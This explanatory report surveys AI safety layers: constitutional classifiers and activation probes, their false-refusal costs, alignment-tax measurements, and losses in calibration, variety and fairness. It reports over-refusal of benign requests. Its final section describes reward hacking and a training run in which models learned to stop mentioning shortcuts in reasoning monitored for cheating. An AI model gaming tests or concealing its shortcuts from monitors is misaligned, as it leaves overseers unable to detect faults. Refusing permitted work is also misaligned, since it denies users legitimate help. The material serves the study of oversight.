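The first version had a cautious threshold and refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The developers then listed many more kinds of harmless content and chose new thresholds that limited false positives. An improved version covering chemical weapons blocked over 95% of test attempts to obtain forbidden information, compared with 14% for safety training alone. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

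The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals. The refusal rate also depends on how much the filter covers. The same method with a broader constitution, which included biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, had a false positive rate of about 1.74%. The chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of a set of hard chemistry questions but only 1.5% of easier ones, so a working chemist would notice the filter much more than an average user.

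Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made three changes. A single "exchange classifier" now judges the answer together with the request. A cheap first check screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive classifier. Finally, the first check became a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the internal activity that the main model already produces as it writes, so it costs almost nothing to run. The table compares the stages of development:

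| System | Computing cost relative to the earlier design | Share of live traffic refused | Serious failures per million adversarial test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 0.073% | 19 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 9 |
| Two-stage system | 28% | 0.036% | 9 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5 |

The final system sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. If the earlier design still added about a quarter to the cost of running the model, the new one would add about 1%.

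The other improvements are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two intermediate ones. Its failure rate is based on a single serious failure in about 198,000 queries, so the real difference in coverage could be larger or smaller than the table shows.

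At Google, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every exchange with a model as capable as the one being checked could double the cost. Their probes for requests related to cyberattacks cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. When the probes decided clear cases and passed about 8% of cases to a larger model, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the margins of error were wide. Probes trained on short requests judged long ones poorly until the researchers redesigned them. Google has since deployed such probes in Gemini.

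### How the leading 2026 models combine the layers

Anthropic and OpenAI both combine safety training with filters. Anthropic also uses filters to offer one model under two sets of rules. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, so anyone can use it. Organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

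The filters cover more than weapons. *Behold Mythos!* reports that classifiers in Fable 5, released in June 2026, flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, copying the model's abilities into another model, and building advanced AI. When a filter triggers, a different model can answer instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early data from Anthropic showing that more than 95% of Fable sessions had no such fallback. Users who worked on security or biology still found the filters sensitive and frustrating.

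A filter can also lower performance on harmless work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. The two models have identical weights, and Anthropic attributed the gap to its cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks were not about cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models states that the classifiers still block some benign uses by design, but produce fewer false positives than when Fable 5 launched.

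OpenAI still uses safe completions for the training layer. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists separate evaluations of them for users under 18 and for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards before release. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a review of the next version's system card, presents safety training and real-time safeguards as separate layers.

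Testing each layer separately can reveal failures that a test of the complete product would miss. The biosecurity organization SecureBio tested versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before release, with and without OpenAI's biology classifiers. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version without the classifiers refused only 2.1% of dangerous biology requests in one test, while comparable versions of earlier models had refused all of them. With the classifiers on, the system blocked every request. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request without the classifiers.

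Refusals of dangerous requests also mean little without the refusal rate for harmless ones. *BioFirewall* (2026) measured both by giving Claude models hazardous and benign biological sequences to screen:

| Model | Hazardous sequences refused | Benign sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |

Sonnet 5 refused slightly more of the hazardous sequences than Opus 4.8 did, but more than five times as many of the benign ones. The test covers each deployed system as a whole, so it cannot show whether training or a filter caused the refusals.

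### What each option requires

The three options require different kinds of control over the model:

| | Pretraining filter | Safety training | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply it | Whoever pretrains the model | Anyone able to train the weights | Whoever runs the model |
| When the cost arises | Once, before pretraining | In each training run | With every answer |
| How to change the rule | Pretrain again | Repeat the safety training | Move the threshold or retrain the classifier |
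| What happens if the weights are public | The knowledge stays missing | Later fine-tuning can weaken it | Each operator decides whether to use one |
| Different rules for different users | Requires separate models | Usually requires separate models | Easy to set for each user |

Control of deployment matters most for output filters. A company that runs its own model can check every answer, but a company that publishes the weights cannot make other operators do the same or recall copies that people have already downloaded. For openly released models, the constraint therefore has to be in the weights, and pretraining filtering is the most durable way to put it there. Developers of such models can still provide a filter for operators who want one. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weight classifier that returns a verdict, a policy category and a confidence level. An operator could use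 these to block clear cases of cyber abuse automatically and send uncertain cases about regulated advice to a human reviewer.

A company that rents a model usually has to use a separate classifier, because a probe needs access to the model's internal activity. A probe is also specific to one model, so the developer has to fit a new probe when the model changes.

Filters on a deployed model are the easiest option to revise. With a constitutional classifier, the developers edit the written rules, generate new examples and retrain a model much smaller than the one it protects. After a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards prompted US export controls, the model returned to the market with a new classifier about three weeks after its launch. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the new classifier blocked the problem in over 99% of cases.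 The model's own refusals can also change quickly. SecureBio delivered its first findings on October 30 and received updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra a week later. A pretraining filter is by far the slowest to revise, because changing what the model should know means training it again from the start.

Trusted users complicate the choice. A vaccine researcher may need information that the general public should not get, and a developer can switch off an output filter for that person. SecureBio points out that the model's own refusals matter more once the filter is off, but those refusals may then block the researcher's legitimate work. For models that stay under the developer's control, O'Brien and colleagues suggest removing the dangerous knowledge from pretraining and keeping it in a separate database that the model can consult only when working for a trusted user.

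## Measuring what safety training costs a language model

Safety training changes weights that a model also uses for everything else, so it can affect answers that have nothing to do with safety. Researchers call the resulting loss of ability the alignment tax, or safety tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

Here Φ is the model's score on a set of general tests, θ_pre is its weights before safety training, and θ_safe is its weights afterwards. A negative tax means the model's score improved. With a different Φ, the same subtraction measures changes in calibration or variety of answers.

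### What an ideal constraint would cost

As the previous section showed, ideal training multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and divides by Z. On an arithmetic question no answer is forbidden, so every answer gets the same safety reward c. Z then equals exp(c/β), which cancels the multiplier and leaves the probabilities unchanged. A perfectly trained safety constraint therefore does not reduce the model's performance on questions it does not cover, but it does make the model less helpful where it applies, for instance when a chemist with a good reason asks for a forbidden procedure.

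If a safety-trained model gets worse at arithmetic, the likely causes are poor data, too much training or bad generalization. Three tests help to find out which:

1. **The same base model with and without safety training.** Many published comparisons set a pretrained model against a finished chat model, which mixes the effect of safety training with that of learning to follow instructions. A third copy, trained for as long on harmless examples, shows how much any extra training would have cost.
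2. **Matched refusal rates.** The developer saves copies of the model at several points in each training run and compares those that refuse the same share of harmful requests. Otherwise a method can look cheap because it made the model less safe. Refusals of ordinary test questions need a separate count, since they lower the score without any loss of ability.
3. **Recovery.** The developer tries to bring the ability back with a better prompt, a few worked examples or a short period of retraining on ordinary tasks. If it returns quickly, training had suppressed it and not erased it. Retraining can also undo the safety training, so the developer has to measure refusals again.

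### Losses in reasoning

The alignment tax became widely known in 2022, when OpenAI reported that its InstructGPT models, trained with human feedback, did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of question answering and translation. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the feedback training removed much of the loss. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues later found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models was the best remedy they tried, though a small loss remained. The survey defines the tax as an inevitable sacrifice, but later experiments have put that in doubt.

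Recent measurements mostly concern reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started from s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They trained it on 1,000 safety examples, going through them five times. One dataset paired harmful requests with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a direct refusal. The other, SafeChain, contained long reasoning about each request. The table gives average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 harmful requests that the model answered harmfully:

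| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training, then direct refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training, then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on direct refusals made the model safe but left it worse at reasoning than before it had any reasoning training. One of the three tests, the AIME mathematics competition, has only 30 questions, so its result is noisy. But accuracy on another test, the 500-question MATH500, also fell from 91.6% to 48.8%.

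Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable, but some of their own results suggest otherwise. On a second model, LIMO32B, training on SafeChain lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. A third model, made by DeepSeek, lost only one point of accuracy, although SafeChain also removed only a small part of the harm. A larger DeepSeek model wrote SafeChain's text, and Huang and colleagues suspected that safety data reduces accuracy less when it resembles what the model would write itself.

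### Better data and smaller updates

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested that idea on the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1. They had the model restate the reasoning and the answer of each safety example in its own words. They threw out rewrites that ran too long or that commented on the task instead of doing it, and used the original text in those cases. They then trained one copy on the original data and another on the rewritten data, with identical settings. Before safety training the model scored 57.8% on reasoning and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful requests. Afterwards the results were:

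| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safe answers, original text | Safe answers, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusals | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

The last row is the cleanest comparison because the two copies are equally safe on average. Rewriting the data removed more than half of the loss, so the wording of the examples must have caused that part. The gain is larger for direct refusals, but those copies are less closely matched in safety. On one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), safe answers fell from 98.8% to 91.2%. For STAR-1, rewriting removed only a fifth of the loss. No version got back to 57.8%.

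Xie and colleagues also varied the amount of data. Reasoning got worse as they used more of the original safety data and improved as the share of rewritten data grew. Ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, which suggests that five passes through a large dataset is far more training than refusals require.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept the direct-refusal data and changed how training alters the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix W and learns a small correction:

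W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the size of the correction. For a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix, ordinary fine-tuning can change 25 million numbers independently, while LoRA with r = 1 learns 10,000.

The researchers trained three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and tested a saved copy after every pass through the data, so they could compare models that were similarly safe. LoRA with r = 1 made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their reasoning close to the original, with slight losses on some tests and gains on others. Full fine-tuning had changed most layers of the largest model in the equivalent of 40 to 100 independent directions, whereas refusing seems to need only one or a few. With the data and the level of safety nearly the same, LoRA avoided most of the loss in reasoning that full fine-tuning caused.

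Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test jailbreaks, and LoRA no longer helped when they applied it to a model trained only to follow instructions. The LoRA finding is consistent with their theory, based on a simplified linear model, which predicts that a correction with more directions than necessary does less damage when the ability to be preserved is complex.

More recent methods have the same goal. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* restricts each update so that, to a first approximation, it preserves general ability. *SAVeR²* (2026) first teaches the model to reason about safety, then trains it on requests selected for moderate difficulty, using rewards that a program can check. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic alignment data to the pretraining mix and reports only a marginal effect on general ability. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), citing earlier experiments, says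 that ability lost through alignment can be partly recovered and that alignment sometimes improves ability.

The 31-point loss that Huang and colleagues measured is therefore best read as the result of a crude method, a separate final stage of training on safety data alone. DeepSeek reports that a final stage of reinforcement learning for its R1 model aimed to improve harmlessness and reasoning together. The loss in the leading models of 2026 could be quite different, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss.

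### Losses in calibration

A language model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then answers 100 more with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0, so the error is 0.10.

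OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave the best-known early figures. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the calibration error was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after post-training (all training after pretraining). *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found larger increases on 22,267 factual questions, from 0.018 to 0.262 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.017 to 0.264 for Mistral-Nemo-12B. The pretrained models made high-confidence errors on at most 0.5% of the questions. They usually gave wrong answers a low probability, while the post-trained models often gave invented answers a probability of 95% or more.

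The formula for ideal training explains how this can happen without any bad data. Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4, and on questions like this one A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. The developer rewards correct answers with 1 point and sets β to 0.1. Training multiplies A's probability by exp(6) and B's by exp(4), which after rescaling gives A a probability of 92%. The model is now overconfident, since A is still right only 60% of the time. Its accuracy still rises from 52% to 58% because it gives the better answer more often. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the same combination in real models, where feedback training can hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

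Here the cause is the reward, which has nothing to do with safety. Other features of post-training add to the problem. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing improves a model's average score. Research reviewed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct. Most of these studies compare a pretrained model with a finished one, so they cannot show how much of the loss comes from safety training. *BaseCal* (2026) has a better design for this because it plots the calibration of the open model Olmo 2 after successive stages of post-training.

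The lost calibration can be at least partly recovered. *BaseCal* corrects a trained model's confidence using signals from its own base model, without labelled answers. A simpler method rescales the trained model's probabilities to match those of the base model. A company that only rents a model usually can't access its base version, but it can ask the model to state its confidence in words. For instruction-tuned models, stated confidence has proved better calibrated than the underlying probabilities, although both tend to be too high.

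### Losses in variety

In the example above, training also cut the share of answer B from 40% to 8%. That is useful if B is usually wrong, but it gives the user less variety if A and B are two plots for a story or two reasonable views on a disputed question.

A model can satisfy a safety constraint without this loss. An ideal penalty on a forbidden answer leaves the relative frequencies of the allowed answers unchanged, as the comparison with a perfect filter showed. To test for the loss, the developer asks the base model and the trained model the same question several hundred times, discards forbidden answers and compares how often each remaining answer appears. If two acceptable answers came up in a ratio of 2 to 1 before training and 20 to 1 afterwards, the training did more than enforce the constraint.

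The wording of the question matters too. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on questions phrased in different ways. The chat version's answers depended more on the phrasing, which the paper interprets as a sign that post-training may cause overfitting. The base version was already well calibrated on each phrasing. A tester who repeats a single prompt can therefore mistake a habit tied to that prompt for a general loss of variety. To avoid this, the tester can also sample across paraphrases, then ask for several different answers in one reply to see whether the model can still produce the missing ones.

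### Accuracy about groups

Developers also try to stop language models from treating groups of people unfairly. The simplest constraint requires the same answer whichever group a question mentions, which gives wrong results where the groups do differ. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 favour a model that ignores group differences.

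Each of the eight benchmarks has 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Half call for distinguishing between two groups, and half call for treating them alike. Four benchmarks are descriptive and test knowledge of facts, such as which religious groups could argue for asylum from a given country. The other four are normative and depend on stated values, such as that a false assumption does more harm when it matches a stereotype.

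The legal benchmark uses 66 scenarios drawn from American case law, each worded in about 15 ways. One question is which headpiece a clothing store might refuse to allow at an interview if it forbids employees to wear anything on their heads. The right answer is a baseball cap, because employers must reasonably accommodate religious dress such as a hijab.

Wang and colleagues score the answers in two ways:

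DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

On questions where the groups differ, A counts answers that pick the right group, B those that pick the wrong one and C those that pick neither. D and E count answers that pick one group or the other when the right answer is neither. DiffAware measures how many real differences the model recognizes, and CtxtAware measures how often the distinctions the model draws are warranted. Random guessing scores one third on both.

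Suppose a model has A = 600, B = 100 and C = 300, and wrongly separates the groups on 200 of the other 1,000 questions. It scores 0.60 on DiffAware and 0.75 on CtxtAware. If an instruction to be unbiased changes the counts to A = 300, B = 50 and C = 650, and the model now wrongly separates the groups on only 50 questions, DiffAware halves to 0.30, but a benchmark that measures only unequal treatment would record an improvement from 200 errors to 50.

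Real models showed a similar pattern in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on existing fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Wang and colleagues then gave three larger models four published debiasing prompts, one of which said it was illegal to consider any protected characteristic. DiffAware scores fell in nearly every case, most sharply on the normative questions, though the asylum questions were an exception. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation changed their answer to neither sex when told to be fair.

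This loss comes from the constraint itself, so better data would not help. A model told to ignore every group difference has to answer wrongly wherever the law or the facts distinguish between groups. The developer has to write the exceptions into the rule, and a prompt alone may not be enough. When Wang and colleagues told models that fairness can require different treatment, DiffAware rose on the normative questions but CtxtAware generally fell, which means the models drew more distinctions, including wrong ones.

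The evidence against training is weaker than the evidence against prompts. Instruction tuning raised both DiffAware and CtxtAware scores for five models with a public base version. Post-training as a whole therefore helped, although some part of it may still push models towards ignoring differences. More capable models scored higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. Wang and colleagues think DiffAware scores depend more on how developers align a model than on its capability.

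The benchmarks do not cover medicine. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that clinical models can be worse at correcting racial disparities when they ignore race, and patients could miss out on screening under the race-blind diabetes model described earlier. Researchers would need a separate test to find out whether safety or fairness training causes such errors in a chatbot's medical answers.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models may score low because they use a simple rule of thumb instead of making the harder judgment of whether a case calls for equal or different treatment. If so, better prompting could recover much of the ability. The paper tests ten Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on the normative questions only, because a wrong answer to a descriptive question may just mean that the model does not know the fact.

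### Shortcuts that a model stops mentioning

Besides making a model's answers worse, a constraint can hide a fault from developers looking for it. Reasoning models sometimes earn a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended, which is called reward hacking. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected results. The model often mentions the shortcut in its written reasoning, so developers can monitor that reasoning for signs of cheating.

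In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to this written reasoning. It was a small run and not part of any production model. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to reward hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
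| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who watched only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. If hacks rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the silent ones rose from 11 to about 46.

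Suppose an honest attempt scores 0.4 points on average, a shortcut scores 1, and mentioning the shortcut incurs a penalty of 0.7. A shortcut the model mentions then scores 0.3, less than an honest attempt, but one it doesn't mention still scores 1, however large the penalty. Training reinforces whatever scores best, so a model penalized for a visible sign of a fault can learn to hide the sign without fixing the fault. The covariance penalty for classifiers had a similar weakness, since a model could bring the covariance to zero and still accept the two groups at very different rates.

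Google also had a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused more hacking, because models can learn new shortcuts during any training run. The result also comes from a single small run, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

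A developer can instead penalize the shortcut itself wherever a test can detect it in the finished work, and withhold the reasoning from the grader so that it remains useful for monitoring. To find out whether a constraint has hidden a fault, the developer needs a second measure that was not used in training, such as a manual check of a random sample of solutions, including those whose reasoning shows no sign of a fault.
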